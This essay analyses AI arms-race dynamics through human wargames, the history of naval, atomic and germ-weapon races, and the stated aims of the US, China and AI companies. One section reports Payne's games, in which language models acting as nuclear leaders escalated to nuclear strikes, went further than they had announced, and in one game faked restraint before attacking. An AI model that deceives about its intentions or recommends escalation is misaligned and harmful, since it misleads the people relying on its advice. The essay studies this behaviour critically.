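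Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to build the final AI together, and when they did, at least one of them usually broke the agreement. The teams that cheated tended to have large research programmes, which gave them the best chance of winning alone. The facilitator asked each team in secret whether it would comply or try to defect, and how easily it could defect depended on how much effort the teams had put into verification. This gave every team a private chance to cheat, which may partly explain why cheating was so common.

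In almost every game, the facilitator also asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait. No team delayed because of safety concerns, although many players knew about the dangers and some had argued for caution earlier in the same game. In some games, players agreed to pause at an earlier stage, which the facilitators say often prevented a catastrophe. This contrast fits the repeated race model, in which restraint becomes harder to sustain as the finish approaches. But players may simply have worried less about consequences once the game was nearly over.

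The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often requires an agreement in which each side promises to let the other keep its independence and form of government, whoever wins. This would remove much of a security seeker's reason to attack. They recognize that the winner might break its promise and that some states want more than independence. They give the example of Russia, which is trying to annex territory and so would be unlikely to be satisfied with such an agreement.

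Intelligence Rising is better at revealing possible moves than at measuring how likely they are. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They have written records for only 17 of the 43 games and give no count of attacks by losing teams. The players were mostly young, well-educated people in Europe and North America, and many were already interested in the risks of AI. Players representing China generally took safety seriously, at least as much as those representing the United States. Their choices show how a largely Western group imagined the Chinese government, but are weak evidence about what that government wants.

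### Rising and declining powers played by language models

Language models can play many more games than people can, and they write out their reasons. *AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026), reports on 21 games in which language models acted as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Payne used three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match what they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Whichever state escalated further gained territory, and a large enough gain ended the game.

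In the scenarios about a shift in power, one state was rising and the other was the declining leader of the existing order. Payne told the rising state in the prompt that success would establish it as a major power and that failure would confirm its subordination. The declining state was told that looking weak would speed up its decline and encourage other challengers. This comes close to pairing a revisionist with a security seeker, since the rising state had something to gain and the declining state had something to lose.

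To justify fighting, rising states argued that they had to take their chance, while declining states argued that retreat would destroy their credibility around the world. In every game of this type, Payne found talk of closing windows of opportunity and of acting before the balance shifted. He counts this as strong support for power transition theory, which holds that war is most likely when a rising state catches up with a dominant one.

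The support is weaker than it looks, because the models were partly repeating their instructions. One copy of Claude, playing the rising power, cited the scenario's statement that "this opportunity may not come again". Some games also combined greed and fear, so they can't show which motive caused the escalation. State A was the aggressor in every game, even when it was the declining power, so it was sometimes instructed both to press for advantage and to fear decline. In one of these games, Claude wrote that it was "the aggressor with limited time before my position deteriorates further".

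Across all scenarios, the aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models. Such a close result in so few games is weak evidence about whether the side seeking gains has an advantage.

The choice of model mattered more than the role it played. When different models played each other without a deadline, Claude won all six of its games and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games. In a crisis over an alliance, Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear attack within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same crisis for 40 turns and went no further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Differences between leaders may matter just as much in real crises. A race model with "China" and "the United States" as players treats each as having fixed preferences, but these could change with a new government.

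GPT-5.2 played very differently under a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all its games with a time limit, compared with 17 per cent of those without one, and it won six of its eight time-limited games against other models. The scenario most like an AI race was a contest for rare minerals that would decide technological leadership for a generation. Whoever held more territory after 15 turns won everything. As in the race models where somebody always wins, failing to win the prize meant losing it to a rival. GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the last turn, reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

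The scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes, such as the survival of the regime or an expected nuclear attack, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the stories. This limits any comparison with the losing teams in Intelligence Rising, which also attacked near the end.

The games also illustrate a weakness of using low-stakes trials to test a rival's motives. Claude's mild actions matched its announced intentions 84 per cent of the time. When it chose options in the middle range, from about the nuclear threshold to the first use of tactical weapons, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents could see this record but did not adapt to it. A revisionist in Kydd's model similarly fakes restraint when the stakes of a trial are too low. In one game, GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint over 18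 turns and then launched several nuclear strikes on the nineteenth, although Payne is unsure whether it planned this.

No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to its rival. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of all actions. Threats also seldom worked, and opponents backed down after only a quarter of 268 nuclear-level actions. If real competitors behaved like this, buying off a revisionist and deterring one would both be much harder than the bargaining models suggest.

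The rules may explain much of this stubbornness. A state that escalated less than its rival lost territory, and both sides were warned in their prompts that backing down would be disastrous. Mutual destruction occurred only if both states chose all-out nuclear war in the same turn, so a lone attacker could devastate its rival and win. These rules give every player some of a revisionist's incentives and largely remove the shared disaster that restrains players in the race models.

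Language models are also trained on text that includes books on nuclear strategy and theories of international relations. When a model reasons as a theory predicts, it may be reproducing the theory instead of providing independent evidence for it. Payne based his two states loosely on the Cold War superpowers, which would have made it easier for the models to reproduce what they had read. He also cites research by Lamparth and colleagues, who compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in the description of the scenario strongly affected them.

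Payne's results may be better evidence about AI advisers than about states. Governments are already exploring how to use AI systems to analyse crises, and a system that seemed cautious in testing could recommend escalation when its prompt described a deadline or a closing window of opportunity. Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested, and they may not share the same tendencies. But officials who ask an AI system how to respond to a rival's progress will often describe the situation as a race they are about to lose, and Payne's games suggest that this description could change the advice.

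## The historical record: arms races, treaties and dissatisfied powers

Governments that raced to build battleships, atomic bombs and germ weapons had far more at stake than the players in any experiment. Political scientists have long counted such races and the wars that followed them, and one of their theories makes a prediction specifically about revisionists.

A. F. K. Organski proposed *power transition theory* in 1958, against the prevailing view that a balance of power keeps the peace. In his account, the strongest state builds an international order that suits it, and most others accept that order or are too weak to object. War is likely mainly when a state that is dissatisfied with the order becomes about as strong as the leader, because it then has both a motive and an opportunity to fight. A rising state that is satisfied with the order can overtake the leader peacefully, as the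 United States overtook Britain.

In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler looked at 20 cases of competition between the strongest powers since 1860. Five of the ten cases in which the challenger was overtaking the leader ended in a major war, and none of the other ten did. The sample is very small. Organski and Kugler also didn't measure whether the challengers were dissatisfied, so they tested only half of the theory.

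Lemke and Werner (1996), in *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War*, tried to test the other half of the theory. They also extended it to weaker states by treating the world as a set of local hierarchies, each with its own dominant power. Chile and Argentina, for instance, might fight over the order in their part of South America without challenging the United States. To group the states, Lemke estimated how quickly each one's power faded with distance and difficult terrain, using old travel records, including missionaries'. Lemke and Werner took a challenger to be committed to changing the status quo if its extraordinary military build-up exceeded the dominant state's. War was significantly more likely when the two states were equally strong and when the challenger was building up faster. Lemke (2002) later found that parity and dissatisfaction were both associated with war in Africa,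 the Far East, the Middle East and South America, although the size of the effect varied between regions.

The dissatisfied state isn't necessarily the one that attacks. In *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, an MIT student thesis, Fogg (2009) analyzed more than 571,000 observations of pairs of states between 1821 and 2001 and found that the revisionist state did not usually start the war, and that faster shifts in power made war more likely. Both results fit the bargaining models, in which a declining state attacks early because its rival cannot promise to be moderate later. However, Fogg largely equates the revisionist state with the rising one, and a rising state may be content with the status quo.

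### Do arms races lead to war?

A separate group of studies compares military disputes that followed an arms race with disputes that did not, and counts how many became wars.

| | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample (1997) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

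Later studies found a weaker link between arms races and war than Wallace did. He had counted the world wars many times, once for each pair of enemies, and his measure of arms races probably included build-ups by one side alone. When Diehl corrected for such problems, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. Sample tried several combinations of measures and data and concluded that arms races do make escalation more likely, though by far less than Wallace had thought. Her figures in the table are for disputes involving major powers. About three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race ended without a war.

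All three studies share a bias because they start with disputes. An arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding disputes would not appear in their data. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, therefore started with pairs of long-term rivals between 1816 and 1993 and identified their arms races whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, and found no sign that arms races deterred either. Their statistical model was meant to allow for the possibility that hostility causes arms races and wars separately.

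None of this shows why the states were racing. Two frightened states could arm and then blunder into a war that neither wanted, or a revisionist state could arm because it was already planning a war. Both would count as an arms race followed by a war. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* argues that a sense of threat is not enough to explain arms races, because they are so wasteful that states should prefer to settle their disagreements first, just as they should prefer a settlement to a war. It treats an arms race as a costly way for uncertain rivals to learn about each other, and finds that races are most likely when they are competing over something important.

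Both ambition and insecurity contributed to the arms races before 1914. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, political and military leaders saw armaments as opportunities as well as threats, and used them to intimidate or outmanoeuvre their rivals. Counting ships alone would not reveal these motives.

### Inferring motives from weapons

A more serious problem with Lemke and Werner's measure is that it infers dissatisfaction from a military build-up, which fear can also cause. Suppose two security seekers distrust each other and both arm, but the challenger arms faster because it feels more exposed. Their method would classify the challenger as committed to changing the status quo. If war followed, the case would count as evidence that dissatisfaction causes war, although fear had caused both the build-up and the war. Applied to an AI race, the same method would classify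 whichever country was building data centres fastest as the revisionist.

Other scholars have inferred satisfaction from alliances, assuming that a satisfied state will have much the same allies as the dominant power. But Gibler and Kang, in *An Assessment of the Validity of Empirical Measures of State Satisfaction*, found little correlation among the leading measures, so a state that one study counts as satisfied may count as dissatisfied in another. They propose using the interest rate that a government pays to borrow, and report that it predicts the behaviour of satisfied and dissatisfied states better than the alternatives. This avoids inferring motives directly from weapons, but it may not escape the problem entirely, because lenders are likely to charge more if they think a government is about to fight.

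Nioutsikos argues that motives also determine whether two simultaneous build-ups are an arms race, and that the difficulty of identifying them has brought research on Greece and Turkey to a stalemate. Powell defines a dissatisfied state as one that expects more from war than from its present share. This definition adds to the problems of power transition theory, because a state can become dissatisfied in this sense simply by growing stronger, so parity and dissatisfaction are no longer separate causes.

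Historians can sometimes do better than statisticians because they can read what leaders told each other in private. The naval treaties between the world wars, the atomic bomb and the Soviet biological weapons programme are all well documented, and each shows a different mixture of ambition and fear.

### Battleships: a treaty that outlived its supporters

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned enormous new fleets. Japan was spending close to a third of its government budget on its navy. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the three countries, along with France and Italy, agreed to limit their battleships and battlecruisers and to build almost no new ones for ten years. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of these ships and Japan 315,000, or 60 per cent as much.

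Japan had wanted 70 per cent of American tonnage. Its naval planners thought that an American fleet crossing the Pacific would need to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defending fleet. The American fleet would be 43 per cent stronger than Japan's at a 70 per cent ratio and 67 per cent stronger at 60 per cent. In their view, the ten-point difference decided whether Japan could defend itself. But a fleet that could keep the Americans away could also protect an army conquering China, so the demand suited both a security seeker and a revisionist.

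American negotiators held out for 60 per cent because their codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would accept it. In return for Japan accepting the smaller fleet, the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, which made Japan much harder to attack. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also agreed because he thought Japan could not afford a war with America, since only America was rich enough to lend it the money.

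The agreement resembles the inspection case in the simple race model. A battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that foreigners can watch, so a country that cheated could not expect to race alone for long. Japan therefore had to compare the treaty with an open race against a much richer country. Even an ambitious government could prefer the treaty, so Japan's acceptance does not show that it was content with the status quo.

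The system broke down because Japan's leaders and their aims changed, not because of cheating, although some Japanese cruisers were heavier than the treaty allowed. In 1930 the government accepted limits on smaller warships too, and naval hardliners accused it of usurping the emperor's command of the armed forces. A nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the following year. In September 1931 army officers seized Manchuria without authority from Tokyo. The navy then forced many of the treaty's supporters into retirement. In December 1934, after demanding equality with Britain and America, Japan gave two years' notice that it was leaving the treaty.

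By 1934, all the values in the race model had changed. The Depression and foreign tariffs had made the status quo worse for Japan, and success in Manchuria had made expansion look more rewarding. An open race also looked less hopeless, because the United States had for years built fewer ships than the treaty allowed. The published race models could explain why Japan signed the treaty in 1922 and, with different values, why it left in 1934, but not how those values changed.

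Japan's leaders misjudged the naval race. In 1940 Congress approved a 70 per cent expansion of the American fleet. Japanese planners calculated that their fleet would fall from about 70 per cent of the American fleet's strength in late 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944. The United States had also cut off Japan's oil in response to its advance into Indochina. Japan attacked in December 1941, while it still had a chance. It had left the treaty largely to pursue its ambitions and attacked partly because it feared decline, so a researcher who classified its motive from the attack alone could miss the earlier role of ambition.

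Power transition theory fits Japan's case badly if the challenger has to match the dominant state in overall strength, because Japan's economy was never close to America's. Lemke and Werner's version, which applies the theory to local hierarchies, fits better because Japan's navy was a match for the forces that America could bring to the western Pacific. A state that is weaker overall may still be strong enough to fight for what it wants in its own region.

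### The atomic bomb: when the original reason disappears

The United States began its atomic bomb project out of fear of a German one. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on a bomb. Once the two countries were at war, each keeping its work secret, no agreement between them was possible. In 1942 the German government decided not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, but the Americans did not know this and kept racing Germany for another two years.

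In November 1944 an American intelligence team in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The Manhattan Project nevertheless sped up. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left at the end of that year because he no longer saw a reason for the project. He is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. Others thought the bomb could end the war with Japan. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, testified in 1954 that he had come to regard Russia as the real enemy within about two weeks of taking charge in 1942. Historians still disagree about how much the wish for an advantage over the Soviet Union influenced the decision to use the bomb.

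In the race model, even an ordinary security seeker will race alone if the risk of disaster is below about 5 per cent. A contented state developing a powerful and apparently safe weapon will therefore finish building it after its rival drops out. The Americans' decision to continue alone thus doesn't show that they were revisionists, either all along or once they could see victory. It would be evidence of revisionism only if the danger had been high enough to stop a state that wanted only security.

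At a secret meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans, and the physicists briefly thought the danger might be very high. Hans Bethe soon found serious errors in the calculation, but as Stafford and colleagues recount, some worry remained until the first test in July 1945.

Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Taken literally, this limit would equal his enmity if he thought that stopping would certainly let Germany win. His enmity would then be 0.000003, compared with 0.52 for the ordinary security seeker. But he gave the figure in a 1959 interview, and there is little sign that anyone used it to make a decision during the project. The physicists instead checked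 the calculation, which they could do with little effort because the answer depended on physics and not on how fast anybody was working.

Albert Speer's memoirs suggest that a shared disaster might deter even an extreme revisionist. Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a nuclear reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was unhappy at the thought of turning the Earth he ruled into a burning star. If Speer is right, Hitler cared more about a disaster than the invented wolf does, since the wolf has little to lose. But Speer was writing long afterwards, and Germany had a sufficient practical reason to abandon its bomb project, because it expected the work to take too long to affect the war.

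The United States proposed restraint once it had won. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, and the United States would give up its bombs after inspections and penalties were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side asked the other to trust it during the most dangerous period, and the plan failed. The Soviet Union had already begun an all-out effort to build its own bomb and tested one in August 1949.

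The United States didn't use its four-year nuclear monopoly to attack, whereas in some models a leader strikes before its rival catches up. But this may not be a fair test of those models. America had only about nine bombs in the middle of 1946, and a war in Europe would have brought very heavy losses. American leaders also overestimated how much time they had. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb in the middle of 1953.

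Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares America's present lead in AI with its postwar nuclear monopoly. He notes that nuclear arms control had to wait until the 1970s because the Soviets refused to discuss limits before they had caught up. But he argues that China needs an AI agreement now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American attack. His own example suggests otherwise, since the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946 and chose to catch up, like the laggard in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An offer that froze America's advantage would probably appeal to China only if it expected to fall further behind, as Japan did in 1922.

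### Germ weapons: a treaty without inspectors

In 1969 President Nixon unilaterally ended America's offensive biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and soon afterwards greatly expanded its own work, much of it through Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organization that eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

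A revisionist in the simple race model would do the same if there were no inspectors. The Soviet Union plausibly sought an advantage. The United States, its main rival, had just given up its offensive biological weapons program, and new methods of genetic engineering seemed to make possible weapons that no existing vaccine or drug could stop. Soviet planners also intended some of the weapons for long-range missiles, which suggests that they wanted more than protection against an American attack.

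But a security seeker would also have cheated if it was suspicious enough. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later emigrated to America, said that he and his colleagues believed the Americans had merely hidden their own programme. He changed his mind when he visited former American weapons sites in December 1991. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that the United States encouraged this belief by using a double agent to feed the Soviets false information about secret weapons research. Soviet biologists also had a reason to exaggerate the threat, because military work brought them money and equipment they could not otherwise get.

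Secrecy counts against the version of the fear argument in which the programme was a deterrent, because a weapon can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. The programme was useful only for fighting a war or as insurance in case the Americans attacked first, so both motives remain possible. It shows how little an observer can learn about motives from a violation, even with testimony from people who took part.

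The danger to the Soviet Union's own people did not stop the programme either. Stafford and colleagues note that pathogens escaped from Soviet weapons laboratories several times. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government acknowledged the leak only in 1992.

The case doesn't fit the simplest race model well, in which a state races once it learns that its rival is racing. American officials suspected a Soviet violation by 1980, and Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist, gave them much stronger evidence when he defected in 1989. Yet the United States never restarted its own offensive programme. It could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so being cheated did not leave it defenceless. This supports Jervis's point that cooperation is easier for states that can survive being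 exploited.

The other feature is a problem for Kydd's account of reassurance. The secret programme continued for years while Mikhail Gorbachev was making the withdrawals that, according to Kydd, reassured American leaders. Gorbachev did not admit that the programme existed when British and American leaders confronted him in 1990. American leaders may still have been right about his aims. But a leader can give up an empire in public while his government keeps a forbidden weapon, so a rival still has to inspect the laboratories to find out about the weapon.

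### How closely weapons races resemble an AI race

An AI race could have features of all three cases. It is like the battleship race to the extent that it depends on huge data centres, which rivals can see and count. If progress depends more on better algorithms, the race is closer to the germ weapons case, because the important work could take place in ordinary buildings among people doing legitimate research.

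| | Could rivals see the work? | How long did a rival have to respond? | Did the first to finish win for good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Yes | Years | No |
| Atomic bomb | Only through spies | Four years | No |
| Germ weapons | Hardly | More than a decade passed before firm proof | No |
| Decisive AI | Data centres yes, algorithms hardly | Perhaps months | Most race models assume so |

The differences in time matter because restraint is easier to sustain when a rival can catch up before anyone wins. Ferguson reports that the AI company Anthropic estimated competitors would match its hacking-capable model Mythos within six to 18 months. A short gap gives the leader less time to exploit its advantage, but also gives governments less time to notice a violation, argue about what it means and respond. The naval powers, by comparison, had two years' notice that Japan was leaving their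 treaty.

The last column shows the biggest obstacle to drawing lessons from history. Nobody in these races won a permanent victory, so the record doesn't show how a revisionist behaves when it expects finishing first to settle everything. The invented revisionist's prize of 20 represents such a victory, which no battleship or bomb has delivered. A decisive AI, if possible, could be a greater temptation than any these governments faced. Even if it is impossible, leaders who believe in it could behave as Japan's did in 1934, when they overestimated what a race would bring them.

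Haste also contributed less to the dangers of these weapons races than it does in most AI race models. The risk of igniting the atmosphere did not depend on haste, and the Soviet leaks mostly threatened people nearby. The Cold War after both sides had the bomb is a closer parallel. Stafford and colleagues describe how President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviets invaded, although he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a war. He kept the decision secret, so it could not have been meant to deter the Soviets. Eisenhower was defending the status quo, and he accepted a greater risk of shared catastrophe to improve his side's chances of winning.

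## What the United States, China and AI companies appear to want

The invented players are useful only if real competitors resemble them. Nobody can measure a government's V, L and D directly, but its behaviour gives some evidence of each. Its plans for using a lead hint at the prize it expects, its warnings about a rival's victory show how much it fears losing, and its spending on safety shows how seriously it takes a disaster. Each state's satisfaction with the status quo also matters.

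### Satisfaction with the present order

Scholars have argued for more than twenty years about whether China is a revisionist power. In *Is China a Status Quo Power?*, Johnston (2003) applied a set of indicators to China's foreign policy and found that some of its behaviour suggested it accepted the status quo. But China's economy was then a small fraction of its present size, and a state too weak to change the status quo can appear satisfied with it.

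Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, reach a similar conclusion about today's much stronger China. They used software to analyse 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping, focusing on three phrases: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". They conclude that China cares mainly about the stability of its regime, its borders, its sovereignty and its foreign trade. They argue that almost all of its major concerns date back to at least the nineteenth century, and that its aims have not grown with its power.

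*The long game* (Doshi, 2021) concludes that China plans to displace the United States, first in Asia and then worldwide. Doshi identifies three stages from a database he built of Communist Party documents, including memoirs and daily records of senior officials. The Tiananmen protests of 1989, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse made the United States look more threatening to China, which quietly set about weakening America's power over it. After the 2008 financial crisis the United States looked weaker, and China began building its own dominance in Asia. Since about 2016 China has been extending both efforts to the rest of the world. Doshi expects its economic aims to include leadership in artificial intelligence.

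China's behavior in the first of these stages fits a security seeker. The later two stages look more like ambition, because China's aims widened when it thought American power was declining. A frightened state might also wait until its rival was weaker before protecting itself, but it would have less need for protection by then.

Critics of Kang and colleagues doubt that official texts can settle what China wants. In *Correspondence*, a set of letters, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) objects that the data show only "what China says it wants". Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) add, in the same set, that word counts miss the euphemisms Beijing uses when it attacks the United States. They also note that China has become more willing to take risks in disputes with its neighbours as its capabilities have grown, even if its goals are the same.

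China appears to want to change some aspects of international institutions and preserve others. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2025* describes Chinese efforts to insert Communist Party principles into the documents of international bodies and to place Chinese officials at their head. It also says that China has blocked serious attempts to reform the United Nations Security Council. This is consistent with wanting to preserve the current arrangement, which gives China a veto.

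Part of the disagreement is about what counts as revisionist. Kang and colleagues consider China's claim to Taiwan compatible with the status quo because the claim is old and, they say, the rest of the region accepts it. But China does not govern Taiwan, and a state that would risk a war to take the island is a revisionist with limited aims, however old its claim. The substantive disagreement is about how much China wants beyond Taiwan.

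Even the more ambitious China that Doshi describes might be in no hurry. He quotes Xi as saying in 2021 that "time and momentum are on our side". A government that expects to rise without a decisive AI benefits from the status quo, so it has less reason to gamble on a dangerous technology. The United States may have more reason to gamble if its leaders expect China to overtake it, because the status quo would then mean a slow decline.

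### The prize from winning

Even if China wanted to lead the world, it might not see superintelligence as the way to do it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to build it. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and say that China's leaders, at least in public, do not obviously talk or behave as if they were trying to build it before the United States. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

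China's official plans mostly fit this judgement. In 2017 its government aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but the "AI Plus" plan of 2025 focuses on getting people and industries to use AI. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) says Beijing treats AI as infrastructure and has spread it rapidly through factories, ports, power grids and hospitals.

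Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the United States and China "are not converging on the same path to AI leadership". The article's subtitle says neither can achieve true dominance. In an earlier article, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five races between the two countries, including races to innovate, to bring AI into the armed forces and the economy, and to shape the technology that the rest of the world uses. If different countries can win different races, no single victory is worth as much as most race models assume, and even a competitor that wants to overturn the status quo has less reason to race.

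There are reasons to be cautious about Rendall and colleagues' judgement. A secret project would leave little public evidence. American export controls limit the advanced chips that China can buy, so some of its apparent restraint may be forced on it. China would also need little time to join a race if its government decided to, because Chinese companies are close behind. According to the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from an estimated 12 to 14 months to roughly two or three while the United States was tightening its export controls. Rendall and colleagues also warn that American talk of a race could push China into one.

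If they are right for now, the United States faces a rival that is holding back. A security seeker in that position has no reason to race out of fear alone. An American government that raced anyway would have to believe that China was racing secretly or soon would be, that the risk was below about 5 per cent, or that winning would bring more than safety.

American officials have been open about wanting to win. Soon after returning to office in 2025, President Trump signed an order on the need to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", quoted in Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. In July the administration published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". Ferguson notes that in its legislative framework of March 2026, the administration told Congress to stop state laws from obstructing a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". Trump has since written, "WHOEVER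 WINS AI, WINS!"

These statements could come from a government that wants only to keep its present lead, but a leading state can also be revisionist. Under the existing distribution of power, rivals of the United States can deter an American attack with nuclear weapons and have some prospect of catching up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would bring "complete dominance", probably including the ability to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. By gaining that power, the United States would change the world far more than China would by taking Taiwan. A United States that sought a permanent lead for the sake of such power would be revisionist, even if it described its aim as preserving the present order.

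People in leading powers may find this hard to see. Written evidence published by the UK Parliament, under the heading "The West as Revisionist, China as Conservative", argues that established powers in every era have mistaken their own order for a neutral one and so regarded its challengers as illegitimate. Its examples come from trade, environmental rules and maritime law, but the same mistake could affect judgements about AI.

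Even a modest American desire for dominance would be enough for this to matter. If a disaster is worth −20 and p is 10 per cent, a state will hold back alongside a restrained rival only if it values winning at 2.2 or less, just over twice the value that the ordinary security seeker puts on it. A government broadly happy with the status quo could still race to make its position a little more secure.

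American chip policy doesn't show a single-minded pursuit of dominance. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, officials under President Biden restricted chip exports because they thought the first country to reach AGI might gain lasting dominance. The Trump administration has repeatedly loosened the controls and now lets Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced either. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, even cited the need "to win the AI race" as a reason to sell advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Because winning the race can be used to justify both withholding chips and selling them, it is a poor guide to motive.

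AI companies have their own prizes to win, and Ferguson treats their race as separate from the one between states. Ferguson puts the companies' possible capital spending at up to $9 trillion over five years. Investment on that scale requires large revenues whether or not China is competing. If the companies earn more from each new model, they may be in Deadlock.

AI companies also have a reason to describe the AI race as a matter of national survival. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Leading the Future, a political group supported by the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that AI rules would help China gain superiority. Ferguson reports that the group raised more than $125 million in a year. Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying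 with past cases in which groups exaggerated foreign threats because they stood to gain from competitive policies. But Rendall and colleagues also think some of those involved believe what they say.

### The harm from losing

Fear is easy to find on the American side. Aschenbrenner wrote that if America and its allies failed to win, "we risk it all", because a dictator with superintelligence could conquer other countries and make his rule at home permanent. He also wrote, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). His argument therefore depends on a very low L and on the possibility, not the certainty, that China is revisionist.

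The same essay shows how an argument based on fear can lead to an ambitious policy. Aschenbrenner called an international safety treaty "fanciful" because each side would be too tempted to break out of it. He wanted democracies to build a lead, give up part of it for safety if necessary and use the rest to impose safety rules on everyone else. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes that China would not start a preventive war and that an American government would prioritize safety once it was ahead. An American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. Aschenbrenner himself thought that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist the "terrible temptation" to crush opposition.

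Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a gentler proposal in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. His coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority but would also share the benefits of AI with a growing number of countries in return for their support. He hoped that the coalition's adversaries would eventually do better by accepting this bargain than by competing. The offer would make defeat less harmful and so give a frightened rival less reason to race. But China would have to accept permanent military inferiority and trust the winners to keep their promise, a commitment problem that makes such bargains fragile.

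China's fear of losing is harder to document, though the United States has given it some reason to be afraid. ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?* includes the argument that an American policy of ending Communist rule would make the rivalry existential for China's leaders. If they thought the United States wanted total victory, they would have little reason for restraint. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a United States "bent on preserving tech primacy" and a cornered China looking for leverage, possibly over Taiwan. China might then threaten Taiwan to escape American pressure, to gain control of the island, or both.

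A government that said it would risk catastrophe would not necessarily be exceptionally hostile. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, imagine officials accepting a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind a rival seems worse. If the alternative were certain defeat, any state with an enmity above 0.1 would accept a 10 per cent risk. The ordinary security seeker, with an enmity of 0.52, would accept a risk of up to 52 per cent.

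### The cost of a disaster

The American government has shown little sign of being very worried about losing control of AI. One of Trump's first acts was to cancel Biden's basic safety reporting requirements, according to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026). The federal centre responsible for AI standards has a budget of $10 million, which Ferguson says is less than a senior researcher at a leading laboratory can earn. In May 2026 Trump postponed an order on voluntary government reviews of advanced models, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a weaker version in June.

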